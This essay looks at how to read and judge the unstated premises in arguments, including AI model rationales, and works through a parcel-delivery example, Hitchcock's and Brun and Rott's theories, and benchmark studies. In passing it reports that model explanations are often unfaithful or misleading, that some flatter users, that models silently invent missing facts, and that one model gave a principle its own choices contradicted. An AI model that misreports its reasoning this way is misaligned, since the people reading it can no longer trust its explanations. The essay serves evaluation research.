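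Ennis objected that if Vladimir Putin lived in the White House, the White House would be in Moscow. Hitchcock replies using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of such suppositions, in which we change as little as possible in a model of causes and effects. Here, we would suppose that Putin had come to live in the White House somehow, perhaps as a guest, and that the building was still in Washington.

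In the parcel example, suppose the carrier takes everything it collects on Mondays through one depot and always delivers it by Thursday. If the shop had also sent a kettle that Monday, the kettle would have arrived by Thursday. The rule passes the test because it covers the kettle, even though the carrier could end it by changing its timetable.

Suppose standard post takes up to five days, and the shop sends only six parcels on Mondays before it closes down. By luck, all six, including the customer's, arrive by Thursday. Everything the shop ever sent on a Monday by standard post therefore arrived by Thursday, but a seventh parcel might have come on Saturday. So this rule fails, even though it has no exceptions and the model's answer was correct. To tell the two situations apart, a reader has to know why the parcels arrive on time. A timetable helps, and so would a record of thousands of deliveries,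 but six deliveries are weak evidence.

Few postal services are as reliable as the first carrier. Hitchcock extends the test to rules with a qualification, such as "Whatever leaves on a Monday by standard post probably arrives by Thursday." That rule can license the conclusion that the parcel will probably arrive by Thursday. By this test, the model overstated its conclusion, because it wrote "will" without "probably".

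Hitchcock tried to construct generalisations for more than 100 inferences from his two samples. For all but one, he found a generalisation that, if acceptable, would apparently hold for cases that had not occurred. So his requirement suits the way people argue. But the result doesn't show how many of the inferences were good, because a generalisation counted whether or not it was acceptable. He made the judgements himself, and accepts that at least two independent judges would have to confirm them.

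A reader can often apply the test without stating any rule. Hitchcock considers the argument that the contraceptive Depo-Provera is safe because it is effective. He replies that the same reasoning would make the Dalkon Shield safe, since it is also an effective contraceptive, yet it is known to be unsafe. The customer could answer the shop in the same way: "My last parcel also left on a Monday by standard post, and it came on Saturday." One such counterexample refutes a rule that allows no exceptions. Failing to think of one proves little, because the reader may lack imagination.

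### How general the rule should be

An argument can have more than one covering generalisation, depending on which repeated terms the reader replaces with variables. Hitchcock discusses the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. "Marijuana", "alcohol" and "legal" all occur twice, but Hitchcock replaces only the first two. Replacing "legal" as well would give the absurd rule that a substance no more dangerous than another should have all the other's properties, including its chemical ones. Replacing only "marijuana" would give a rule about alcohol alone. It would then be irrelevant to object that the same reasoning would have supported legal heroin in the nineteenth century, when opium was legal, yet that objection does seem relevant.

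The reader must also decide what the variables range over. If they range over activities as well as drugs, a critic could object that driving without a seat belt is no more dangerous than hang-gliding, which is legal. Hitchcock thinks this objection is unfair when the argument is about two mood-altering drugs. He addresses both problems by choosing the most general rule that is plausible in the context.

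Context can narrow the rule a great deal. Ennis and the driver of a rented car had just crossed the bridge from Windsor to Detroit and were looking for the motorway to the airport. Ennis told the driver that they should turn right because the sign to the right said "Chicago". This would be silly as advice to all drivers, so Hitchcock uses facts that both men knew to restrict the rule to people in that position. Similarly, if the shop and the customer both know that the parcel is going to a mainland address, a delivery that took a week to reach an island is not a counterexample.

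This brings some charity back in, as Hitchcock acknowledges when he cites the principle of charity to justify leaving out implausible generalisations. A determined reader could keep narrowing the rule until it had no exceptions. If some of Monday's parcels arrive on Friday, the reader might restrict the rule to parcels that customers expect on Thursday, and find that all of those happened to come on time. The requirement about cases that have not occurred prevents this, because a customer's expectation doesn't make a parcel travel faster. Two careful readers may still disagree, though, about whether the island delivery counts.

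### Why some rules cannot be premises

It may seem safer to write the rule down as a premise anyway. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that this cannot work for every rule. In Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof in Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

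The Tortoise refuses to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, because he doesn't yet accept that Z must be true if A and B are. Achilles asks him to accept that conditional too, and writes it down as C. The Tortoise accepts C, but asks why he should accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles writes down another conditional, D, and then another, E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps.

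Each time Achilles adds a conditional, the Tortoise has one more statement to accept, but he still doesn't infer Z. To draw any conclusion, a reasoner must at some point follow a rule without first adding it as a premise.

However, Weatherson (2009), in *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, points out that Carroll's argument is consistent with there being only one rule, such as the rule that takes us from "P" and "if P then C" to "C". Someone who wants every fact about the post to be a premise can therefore write them all down and use that one rule. Carroll shows that rules and premises are different things, but not that the claim about Monday's parcels has to be a rule rather than a premise.

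### The objection that only the name has changed

A sceptic may say that Hitchcock has only renamed the missing premise. The customer would look up the same fact about Monday's parcels whether he called it a premise or a rule.

Hitchcock replies that it is odd to say an argument has a premise it does not have. Adding the premise makes the argument formally valid, but only someone who already believes that conclusions must follow formally has a reason to add it. He also compares the rule with the formal rule for inferring "C" from "P" and "if P then C". Nobody calls an argument incomplete because its author used that rule without stating it, and he sees no reason to treat a rule about the post differently.

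In *Postscript (on material consequence)*, Hitchcock does find a "kernel of truth" in the missing-premise approach, and elsewhere he accepts that a reader may have to treat facts from the context, such as where the car was, as implicit premises. He also discusses "This sphere is pure gold, so its diameter is less than a mile." The generalisation that every pure gold sphere is less than a mile across fails his test, since someone with enough gold could make a larger one. But anyone who knows how scarce and expensive gold is can be confident that no such sphere exists, without measuring every golden sphere. Hitchcock allows that an unstated premise could rescue this argument. He advises anyone who insists on adding a premise to add a covering generalisation.

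The two sides disagree less in practice than their dispute about names suggests, because both can check the same sentence. Hitchcock adds a restriction on which sentences are worth checking and a reason not to blame the author for leaving them out. Šuster (2018), in *On a Consequence in a Broad Sense*, also prefers this approach for everyday arguments. He finds making every argument deductive attractive for teaching, but objects that it produces implausible hidden premises and preserves truth without preserving probability.

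Plumer, in *The non-existence of “inference claims”*, criticises Hitchcock from the opposite direction. Hitchcock holds that anyone who gives an argument implicitly claims that its conclusion follows. Plumer replies that arguing requires only an inference, and that an added claim about the inference would start a regress of its own. A reader of model rationales can leave this question open, because the test is whether there is a good rule from Monday to Thursday, not whether the model made a claim about one.

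### Judging the licence in a rationale

The number of sentences a rationale leaves unstated is therefore a poor measure of its quality. Suppose a second shop's model writes, "It left on Monday by standard post. Standard post takes at most three days. Three days after Monday is Thursday. So it will arrive by Thursday." This leaves less unsaid than the original sentence. But if the second shop's carrier takes five days and the first shop's takes three, the first shop's shorter rationale is better. Checking each step formally requires writing out the missing sentences, but writing them out doesn't make them true.

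There is also no definite number of unstated premises, because a judge model that has to list them all can always add another conditional, as Achilles did. It would do better to state the covering generalisation for each step and look for an actual or possible case in which the reasons hold and the conclusion fails. For the parcel, it would check whether anything that leaves on a Monday by standard post could arrive after Thursday.

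The result applies to the argument, however the model reached its answer. Where Ennis distinguishes needed and used assumptions, Hitchcock distinguishes the argument's assumption, which is the principle by which the conclusion follows from the reasons, and the arguer's assumption, which the author had in mind. He adds that an arguer uses the argument's assumption even without being aware of it. That can't be true in a causal sense of a model that copied "Thursday" from the customer's message, because the speed of the post had no effect on its answer. To find the arguer's assumption, Hitchcock recommends looking for evidence of what the author believes. His example is Jonathan Barnes, who drew on all of Aristotle's surviving works to understand why Aristotle thought his conclusions followed.

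## Reading the gap against what the author believes

Barnes could look for Aristotle's unstated principles in everything else Aristotle wrote. Brun and Rott (2013), in *Interpreting enthymematic arguments using belief revision*, turn this way of reading into a procedure. They think it is a mistake to search for one missing sentence. People argue from a background of beliefs, nearly all of which they leave unstated. The reader should therefore work out what the author believes, and then ask whether those beliefs and the stated premises together support the conclusion. They write this as:

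B ⊗ P ⊢ c

Here B is the author's *belief state*, P is the set of stated premises and c is the conclusion. The sign ⊗ means adding the premises to the beliefs, and ⊢ means "supports". A belief state contains the author's beliefs and a ranking of which ones the author would give up first.

Brun and Rott's example is a "theological objection" to thinking machines that Alan Turing discussed in 1950. According to the objection, thinking is a function of man's immortal soul, and God has given such a soul to every man and woman but not to any other animal or to machines, so no other animal or machine can think. This leaves open that a machine might get a soul in some other way. A reader could close the gap by adding that nothing has an immortal soul unless God gave it one, that nothing has a soul of any kind unless God gave it one, or just that if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion.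 Brun and Rott see no need to choose, because anyone who seriously raises this objection presumably believes something of the sort, and that is enough for the conclusion to follow.

Turing was only reporting the objection, so his own beliefs are the wrong ones to use. Brun and Rott avoid such cases by considering only authors who argue from their own position and intend their arguments to be deductively valid.

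### From default beliefs to a first test

The interpreter starts with default beliefs, which he ascribes to any author unless he has evidence against them. Following Grandy's principle of humanity, he asks what he would believe in the author's place. He then adjusts the defaults to fit what he knows about this author and her circumstances. In the parcel example, the defaults might include the belief that post takes days rather than minutes. If the prompt contained a timetable, the interpreter would add the delivery time it gives.

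Next, he records which premises and conclusions the author accepts, since people sometimes argue from a premise they doubt or reject. The shop's model generated two assertions, that the parcel left on Monday and that it will arrive by Thursday, so both go into B.

Now B already contains the conclusion, so Thursday would follow whatever the premises were. "The shop sells kettles" would work as well as the dispatch date. To prevent this, the interpreter pretends that the author does not yet accept the conclusion, and removes it from B along with enough other beliefs that it no longer follows from the rest. He then adds the premises and checks whether the conclusion follows. In symbols, the test is (B ÷ c) ∗ p ⊢ c, where c is the conclusion, p is the premises joined together, ÷ removes a belief, and ∗ adds one and drops whatever conflicts with it. Brun and Rott call an argument that passes *enthymematically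 valid*.

Suppose B contains the Monday dispatch, the three-day limit and the Thursday arrival. The dispatch and the limit together entail the arrival, so the interpreter can't remove the arrival without removing one of them. If the author would give up the dispatch first, the limit stays in B, and adding the dispatch again entails the arrival. If she would give up the limit first, the dispatch is still in B, so adding it changes nothing and the argument fails.

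An argument therefore passes only if the author holds the premises she states less firmly than the ones she leaves out. Brun and Rott admit that this requirement is stringent and consider an apparent counterexample. Just after a flash of lightning, someone says, "If there is lightning, there will be thunder soon after, so there will be thunder soon." People usually hold laws of nature more firmly than particular facts, so the test would remove the belief that there was lightning and keep the law, and a good argument would fail. Brun and Rott reply that nobody who has just seen the flash doubts it, and that a speaker who bothers to state the law must think it more open to doubt, perhaps because she is talking to a child.

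But in that case the doubts are the child's. Brun and Rott accept that the relevant beliefs may sometimes be those of the audience, or those shared by everyone in the conversation, but leave this extension to later work. The parcel example seems to need the extension. The model has the dispatch record in its prompt, so it presumably has better grounds for the dispatch date than for any delivery time, and the argument would fail if judged by the model's beliefs. It would pass if judged by the customer's, since he knows roughly how long standard post takes but not when the parcel left.

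### When the first test fails

If an argument fails the first test, the interpreter may have misjudged what the author believes, so Brun and Rott allow the interpreter to revise B until the argument passes. The smallest change that guarantees this is to add the belief that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. They use "if" roughly as in ordinary speech, so someone has this belief if she would accept the conclusion once she came to accept the premises. If B already contains the conclusion, the interpreter removes it before adding this belief and then puts it back.

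This is the bare conditional again, and it would rescue any argument. But here it is a claim about what the author believes, so the interpreter can reject it as implausible. One of Brun and Rott's examples is "Every Catholic priest is male, so John is a Catholic priest." To rescue this, the interpreter would have to suppose that the author can hardly imagine John being anything other than a priest if all priests are male. It is more charitable to suppose that the author made a mistake. By contrast, an interpreter who has never heard of hoplites can reasonably revise B to rescue "Socrates was a hoplite; therefore he was a soldier." Brun and Rott leave it to the interpreter to judge how large a revision is too large.

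The same argument can therefore be valid when one author gives it and invalid when another does. Hitchcock's test depends on whether Monday's parcels really would arrive by Thursday, but Brun and Rott's test would pass the argument of a clerk who believes in a three-day limit that the carrier dropped years ago.

This brings their method closer to identifying what the author relied on but doesn't establish it, because the clerk could believe in the limit and still have copied "Thursday" from the customer's letter.

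### Whether a model has beliefs to ascribe

Default ascription assumes that the author shares our background beliefs, but one might doubt that a language model has beliefs at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a simple argument that it does. Many models can correctly name the capital of France, so we naturally say they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. But the paper points out that neither carrying information nor representing something is enough for belief. For example, a model could represent a three-day delivery because a character in a story is waiting for one, without treating three days as how long the post actually takes.

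*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) requires more of a believer than correct answers, including responsiveness to new information and some logical consistency. A model that believes the limit is three days should change that belief when shown a timetable that gives five.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a way to avoid the dispute about minds. Even a thermostat in some sense represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. We can define belief-like and desire-like states broadly enough to include the thermostat's, and use them to explain what a system does. Brun and Rott's method seems to require only that.

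Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well the beliefs ascribed to a model predict what it does. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had the higher result. They asked each model for 16 outputs per case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred a single number for the model's degree of belief from some of its answers to a case, then used that number to predict its other answers.

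For highly capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. This is good evidence that ascribing beliefs to strong models can be useful. But the beliefs were about yes-or-no facts of a case described in the prompt, and the result may not hold for beliefs about an unstated rule about the post.

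The experiment also doesn't show that models have the beliefs we would have in their place. There is reason to expect that they often do, since they learned from text written by people who use the post, and they answer many everyday questions as we would. But a model's beliefs may be less stable than ours. Chalmers suggests that a model has no stable belief about a question if its answer depends on how someone asks it. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs changed meaningfully as the models reasoned. So it may be more accurate to say that a model holds a belief in one conversation than that it holds the belief in general. For example, a model that usually gives five days for standard post could have worked from three days in this case.

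It is even harder to ascribe to a model an order in which it would give up its beliefs. People's omissions are a clue to that order, because people tend to leave out what they expect their hearers to accept. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, argue that reasoning models (models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering) are not cooperative speakers in Grice's sense. Training rewards them mainly for correct final answers, which usually keeps their text relevant and not blatantly false but doesn't encourage them to write as much as a reader needs and no more. If they are right, we can infer little about how firmly a model holds the three-day limit from its absence in the chain of thought. We may be able to infer more if the model omits the limit from an explanation it writes for the customer.

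### What a log of beliefs would add

Chalmers calls for *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining what an AI system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be true. Finding which concepts are active inside the system is not enough, because the concept of Thursday would presumably be active both in a model that calculated the parcel's arrival day and in one that copied it. We would need to know whether the model represents that the parcel will arrive on Thursday or that the customer expects it on Thursday.

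His long-term goal is *thought logging*, a record of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He would also like *reason logging*, which links each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. For the parcel, a reason log would show whether "Thursday" came from a delivery time, the customer's message or both.

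A log cannot be complete if a system has infinitely many beliefs. Anyone who believes that the parcel left on Monday arguably also believes that it left on Monday or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements or the most significant attitudes. But if Delin and colleagues are right that an assumption is usually a limit on what the thinker considers, the three-day limit may never be an active judgement. It could then be missing from the log even though it shaped the answer.

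Chain of thought can contribute to this project because it is already in sentences, which sometimes include goals and probabilities. Chalmers writes that at best it could serve as a sort of thought log. But it is often unfaithful and probably leaves out key attitudes, and it is less likely to be informative about a system that doesn't use it to reason. It can still give an interpreter the premises, the conclusion and some evidence about the model's other beliefs.

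### Testing an ascribed premise on fresh cases

An interpreter who ascribes the premise "standard post takes at most three days" to the shop's model can check whether the model's answers to new cases agree with that premise. The table shows some changes to the original prompt and the expected answers under two hypotheses.

| Change to the prompt | The model works from the three-day limit | The model copies the customer's day |
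|---|---|---|
| The parcel left on Tuesday | By Friday | By Thursday |
| The customer expects it on Wednesday | By Thursday | By Wednesday |
| The customer names no day | By Thursday | No prediction |
| A notice gives up to five days for standard post | By Saturday | By Thursday |

When the customer names no day, the model's answer shows only whether the model has the belief. It might answer "Thursday" then and still copy the customer's day whenever one is given. To find out whether the model relies on the limit, the interpreter needs cases where the limit and the customer's day lead to different answers.

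Other cases can distinguish between premises that fit the original sentence equally well. For a parcel that leaves on Friday, a three-day limit ends on Monday if it counts calendar days and on Wednesday if it counts working days. The model's answer for a parcel sent by sea would show whether it applies its limit to all post.

Even a perfect set of predictions wouldn't prove that the model used the limit the first time. It may have copied "Thursday" when that day looked reasonable and started calculating only when the customer's day looked wrong. Small changes to the prompt reduce this risk but don't remove it.

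Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested model-written explanations on new cases. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, binary questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five predictor models then guessed that model's answer in a similar case, usually one that differed in no more than two details. The predictors always saw the original question and answer, and they guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The test used 7,000 pairs of original and similar cases.

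Explanations helped for all 18 models, raising the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also express this gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, roughly 35% of the possible gain. Across the models, this share ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

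To test whether a model's own explanation is better than another model's, they replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The share of the possible gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other four families. So a model's own explanation seems to contain some information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack. But most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply after seeing only the question and giving the same answer. A careful reader who guesses the parcel's missing premise may therefore predict the model's behaviour almost as well as they could from its own explanation.

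Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, which that principle would rule out. An unstated preference for saving women would explain both choices, but this hypothesis needs testing on further cases. The researchers took only one answer per question, so chance may also have played a part.

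Their method needs one adjustment for unwritten premises. They avoid new cases that depend on the model's other beliefs about the world, and give an example from earlier work. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, one has to know what it believes a dollar bill weighs. Such cases complicate the testing of a stated explanation. But the missing premise in the parcel example is itself a belief about the world, so a test for it needs cases that depend on that belief, while keeping the model's other beliefs from affecting the result.

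### Asking the model what it assumed

An interpreter could ask the model what it assumed, but the reply would be only another rationale, even if it appears to close the gap by stating, "I assumed that standard post takes at most three days."

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that models can give coherent but misleading explanations, sometimes because they favor answers that please the user. Their explanations can also change between runs. If a model cites three days in one run, five days in the next and the customer's message in a third, no single reply is enough to establish its actual reason. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), which tested older models, found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task. The paper concludes that people can't generally trust such explanations, and that there is no reason to trust free-form ones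 that nobody can check.

The wording of the question also matters. "What delivery time did you assume?" implies that the model assumed one, and a model that copied the customer's day can easily give a plausible figure. "Why Thursday?" reveals less about the expected answer, though the model can still make one up.

The reply is still useful as a hypothesis to test, and it may contain a premise the interpreter would not have thought of. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations they requested from the Qwen 3 models predicted behaviour better than the same models' chains of thought. They suggest this may be because they had asked for the important factors, and because the chains of thought were more than five times as long.

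The interpreter should test the reply in a new conversation, using the original prompt with the dispatch day or the customer's day changed and the reply left out. If the reply is left in, the model receives "standard post takes at most three days" along with the next question. It may then answer "Friday" for a parcel that left on Tuesday because it is following its own reply, even if the limit had no effect on its first answer. If the model's answer in the new conversation still follows the customer's day, it probably did not rely on the premise it claimed to have assumed.

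## Requiring the text to state every premise it needs

Testing a premise that the reader has attributed to the model takes a whole set of new prompts, which few readers will run. A stricter policy requires the model to state every premise the conclusion needs when it offers a rationale for checking. Under this policy, "It left on Monday by standard post, so it will arrive by Thursday" fails because it doesn't say how long standard post takes, and the reader doesn't fill in the missing premise.

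The main argument for this policy is that it prevents judges from giving a text credit for premises they supplied themselves. Govier's warning about charity rests on the same argument. A teacher who fills in the missing line of a pupil's proof and then gives full marks has partly marked her own work, and a judge model that fills gaps in a rationale makes the same mistake.

Strictness also burdens the author less than it used to. A speaker who states what listeners already know risks boring them, but a model can add "Standard post takes at most three days" with almost no effort, and a customer who already knows this can skip it. The added sentence doesn't show that the model relied on that premise, so the strict policy mainly helps in judging whether the argument is good.

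### Gaps that mathematicians leave on purpose

Even mathematicians often depart from the strict policy by intentionally leaving gaps in their proofs, as Andersen (2020) reports in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, a study based on interviews about how they referee papers. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, distinguished three kinds of gap. In an *inferential* gap, the argument the mathematician has in mind is not a proof. In an *enthymematic* gap, the mathematician has a proof in mind but doesn't write all of it down. In an *untraversed* gap, the mathematician hasn't checked every step in detail, even privately, perhaps because a calculation looks routine.

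Nobody leaves an inferential gap on purpose, but mathematicians do leave the other two kinds deliberately, because a proof that spelled out every routine step would be very long and its main idea would be hard to find. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has suggested limiting these gaps so that a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem using only the proof and what she already knows. On this view, an author may leave out what such a reader can readily supply.

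Mathematicians can tolerate gaps in proofs partly because other people check them. Andersen (2021), in *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof*, attributes the reliability of mathematics to the fact that different experts can go through a proof step by step, and that the community accepts it only after several have done so. Her interviews also indicate that refereeing limits how many gaps of certain kinds get into print. The customer waiting for a parcel has no referees to check the model's rationale. Mathematicians' tolerance of gaps is therefore a weaker argument for leniency towards models than it first seems, at least where nobody with the relevant knowledge will read the rationale.

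### Checking each step with a theorem prover

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, put the strict policy into practice with 900 logic puzzles written in ordinary English. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules and gives a conclusion that follows from them in between 2 and 19 different ways. The model has to find as many of these derivations as it can and write after every step which facts, rules and earlier steps it used. The evaluation then works as follows:

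1. A language model separates the derivations from one another and works out what phrases such as "from the previous step" refer to.
2. It translates each step into logical formulas, with the premises the step uses on one side and the step's conclusion on the other.
3. Prover9, a program that searches for formal proofs, tests whether the conclusion of each step follows from those premises.
4. Prover9 also tests whether the final conclusion follows from all the premises used in the derivation.

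Even this procedure requires a little charitable interpretation, since someone has to decide what "the previous step" means. But the translator may not add a rule that the step didn't use.

Wu and colleagues compared the results with human judgements of the same proofs. They also tested judge models that read the proofs directly, without Prover9. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human annotators.

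| Method | Saw a reference answer | Single steps | Whole proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | Yes | 77.25% | 71.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, reasoning first | Yes | 87.19% | 83.59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Yes | 86.11% | 83.91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as translator, with Prover9 | No | 97.57% | 94.85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with Prover9 | No | 98.80% | 95.22% |

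The same DeepSeek model did far better as a translator than as a judge, although it had a reference answer only when judging. This is good evidence that the theorem prover applies the strict standard more consistently than a judge model does, but weaker evidence that the judge models reason badly. The four annotators described in the paper were graduate students who co-authored it, so they probably shared the standard built into the procedure. Some of the judge models' "errors" may reflect a more lenient standard, and the paper doesn't report what share of the disagreements arose this way.

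At least one error was in the other direction. A model had established that if there was a medicinal plant, there was no infection. Under the puzzle's rules, a research team also meant no infection, and there was either a research team or a medicinal plant. The model concluded in one step that there was no infection. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as judge, rejected this step, though it is valid and cites every premise it needs. Prover9 accepted it. The strict policy therefore allows a step of any size, as long as the premises it cites are enough to prove it.

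### A missing rule and a missing proof

Wu and colleagues regard it as an especially serious kind of leniency when a judge model accepts a step that leaves out a premise it needs. In one of their puzzles, Rule 5 states, in their abbreviations, that "Operational" and "Dispensers" together imply "Controlled". The model QwQ-32B had already derived "Operational", and "Dispensers" was given. It concluded "Controlled" by citing these two statements but not Rule 5. Prover9 rejected the step because the two statements alone do not entail "Controlled". The judge models accepted it, which Wu and colleagues call a systematic bias towards what sounds plausible.

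A charitable reader would side with the judges, because the puzzle states Rule 5, everyone involved accepts it, and it is exactly the premise the step needs. The judges are right if the question is whether the facts and rules support "Controlled".

But there is also a case for the strict verdict, because the instructions told the model to state what it used. The benchmark also counts how many different derivations a model finds, distinguished by their premises, and a derivation without Rule 5 is not on the list.

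It also matters why a judge accepted the step. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges may fill in missing rules "from their own priors or context". A judge that used the context read the puzzle carefully and found Rule 5, but one that relied on its priors would have accepted the step even in a puzzle without that rule, because "Controlled" seemed likely. Deleting Rule 5 and asking the judge again could show which it used.

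The same kind of omission can be much more serious. In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) collected algebra problems that range up to and beyond the level of doctoral exams, and had specialists grade models' ordinary-language proofs. The graders first read a correct proof, then pieced together the model's final argument from parts scattered through a long output. They used *gap* to mean a key, non-trivial step that the model leaves unproved while heading in the right direction. This is narrower than the sense used so far and would not include the missing Rule 5.

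Their example concerns groups. The rotations and reflections that leave a shape looking the same form a group, because doing one after another gives a third, and each can be undone. A group is *simple* if, roughly, it can't be broken down into smaller groups, and the task was to prove that no group with 396 elements is simple. The usual method is to suppose that one exists and show that it would need more than 396 elements.

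DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write formal proofs, worked through the case where the group contains 99 subgroups of four elements. Every subgroup includes the identity, the operation that changes nothing, so each has three other elements. The model multiplied 99 by 3 to get 297, added 120 and 176 elements from larger subgroups to get 593, and wrote that this was a contradiction.

The multiplication is correct only if no two of the 99 subgroups share any element except the identity. Otherwise, it counts some elements more than once. Subgroups of this size often overlap. For example, the 12 symmetries of a regular hexagon form a group with three subgroups of four elements. The same method gives 3 × 3 = 9 elements besides the identity, but the subgroups contain only 7 because all three include the half-turn. Jiang and colleagues describe the proof that the subgroups don't overlap, which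 the model skipped, as a difficult and key part of the problem.

The same calculation also leaves out a premise that it doesn't need to state. The figure of 120 comes from 12 subgroups of 11 elements, each with ten besides the identity, and it too is correct only if the subgroups share no other elements. Because 11 is prime, any two different subgroups of that size share only the identity. Readers who have taken a first course in group theory know this, so an author writing for them can leave it out.

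These omissions do not differ in whether the missing statement is true. No simple group with 396 elements exists, so any claim about the subgroups of such a group is trivially true, just as every star with no mass is trivially a planet. But a reader who relies on that already knows the theorem and doesn't need the proof.

Whether a rationale can leave out a statement depends on where the reader would get it. Rule 5 is in the puzzle, and the fact about prime numbers is in standard textbooks. Proving that the 99 subgroups don't overlap is the hard part of the problem, so a rationale that leaves this to the reader shouldn't get credit for it. A judge model could apply this distinction by writing out each missing statement and recording whether it comes from the problem, from common knowledge in the field, or from the judge's own work. If the judge had to work out a difficult proof, the rationale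 should fail.

Some cases fall in between. In another *LogicGraph* puzzle, a research team does its fieldwork in spring or summer, and if it does the fieldwork in summer, it completes its study. A Qwen3 model concluded from these two statements alone that the team completes its study. The puzzle also says that the team has advanced sensors, and that with those sensors, spring fieldwork leads to a completed study too. A reader can repair the argument, but has to notice the missing spring case and combine these two further statements to cover it. Nothing in the model's text suggests that it considered spring. Since the task was to produce the derivation, it seems right to reject this argument.

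It is also not enough for a rationale to state its premises, because one of them may be the part that needed proof. One of the *FATE* problems comes down to showing that a certain polynomial can't be factored. DeepSeek-V3 called this "a known result from algebra" and moved on, although proving it was the main challenge. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 cited as a theorem a statement equivalent to the one it had to prove.

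The strict policy also needs a rule about which premises an author may use without support. In *LogicGraph*, a step can use only the listed facts and rules and the results of earlier steps, but few other tasks come with such a list. One of Jiang and colleagues' prompts allowed models to assume "foundational knowledge" but required every step to be explicit, which leaves open what counts as foundational.

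### When the problem lacks a premise

Sometimes the reader can't find the missing premise anywhere, because the problem doesn't determine the answer. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, built a benchmark of 274 such problems. They started with solvable problems and used language models to map how the solution depended on each condition. They then removed or altered a condition the solution needed and rewrote the problem so that it still read naturally. Three experts checked the results.

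In one of the original problems, a contestant earns 5 points for each correct answer and loses 2 for each wrong one. Olivia answers all ten questions and scores 29, so she got seven right. The altered version says only that correct answers add points and wrong ones subtract them. Olivia may still have got seven right, but she could also have got nine right if a correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 7. In the paper's example, the model invents point values and returns a number.

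Tong and colleagues sort responses into five kinds. The table illustrates them with the case of a parcel whose delivery time the model cannot determine.

| Kind of response | Parcel example | Reward in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | "By Thursday." | −1.0 | 0 |
| Explicit assumption | "Assuming that standard post takes three days, by Thursday." | −0.3 | 25 |
| Abstention | "There isn't enough information to tell." | 0.3 | 50 |
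| Conditional formulation | "If standard post takes *n* days, *n* days after Monday." | 0.6 | 75 |
| Active elicitation | "How long does standard post take?" | 1.0 | 100 |

An explicit assumption satisfies a policy that only requires the text to state its premises, but it earns a negative reward here. The penalty makes sense for Olivia's contest, where nothing favours one scoring rule over another. It seems harsh for a parcel, where three days is a reasonable guess and the customer can see that it is a guess. The customer may well find an estimate of three days more useful than a formula with *n* in it.

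GPT-5 had the highest average score, 20.07, among the models tested without special training. GPT-5 also did the scoring, but human experts agreed with about 98% of its classifications in a sample of its own responses. More recent models may do better.

To improve these scores, Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They altered about 30% of the training problems to remove a premise and used the rewards in the table for those. For comparison, they trained some models only on solvable problems, and others to reply "I don't know" when a problem was unsolvable. The average scores on the benchmark were:

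| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 29.20 | 3.28 |
| Solvable problems only | 8.66 | 5.29 | 6.18 |
| Rewarded for "I don't know" | 48.72 | 49.43 | 51.29 |
| Rewarded by kind of response | 51.73 | 57.20 | 53.56 |

Training only on solvable problems made silent invention much more common in the two Qwen models. One would expect this if the training never includes a problem where the right response is to stop. Llama's score rose slightly, but it was already near the minimum before training.

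The gains from the new method are harder to interpret because a model that abstained on every problem would score 50, so most of the improvement could come from learning to decline. Only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored clearly above 50. But Tong and colleagues report that models asked questions and gave conditional answers more often as training went on. They note that the same five categories determined both the reward and the score, so the small advantage over "I don't know" training holds only by that measure.

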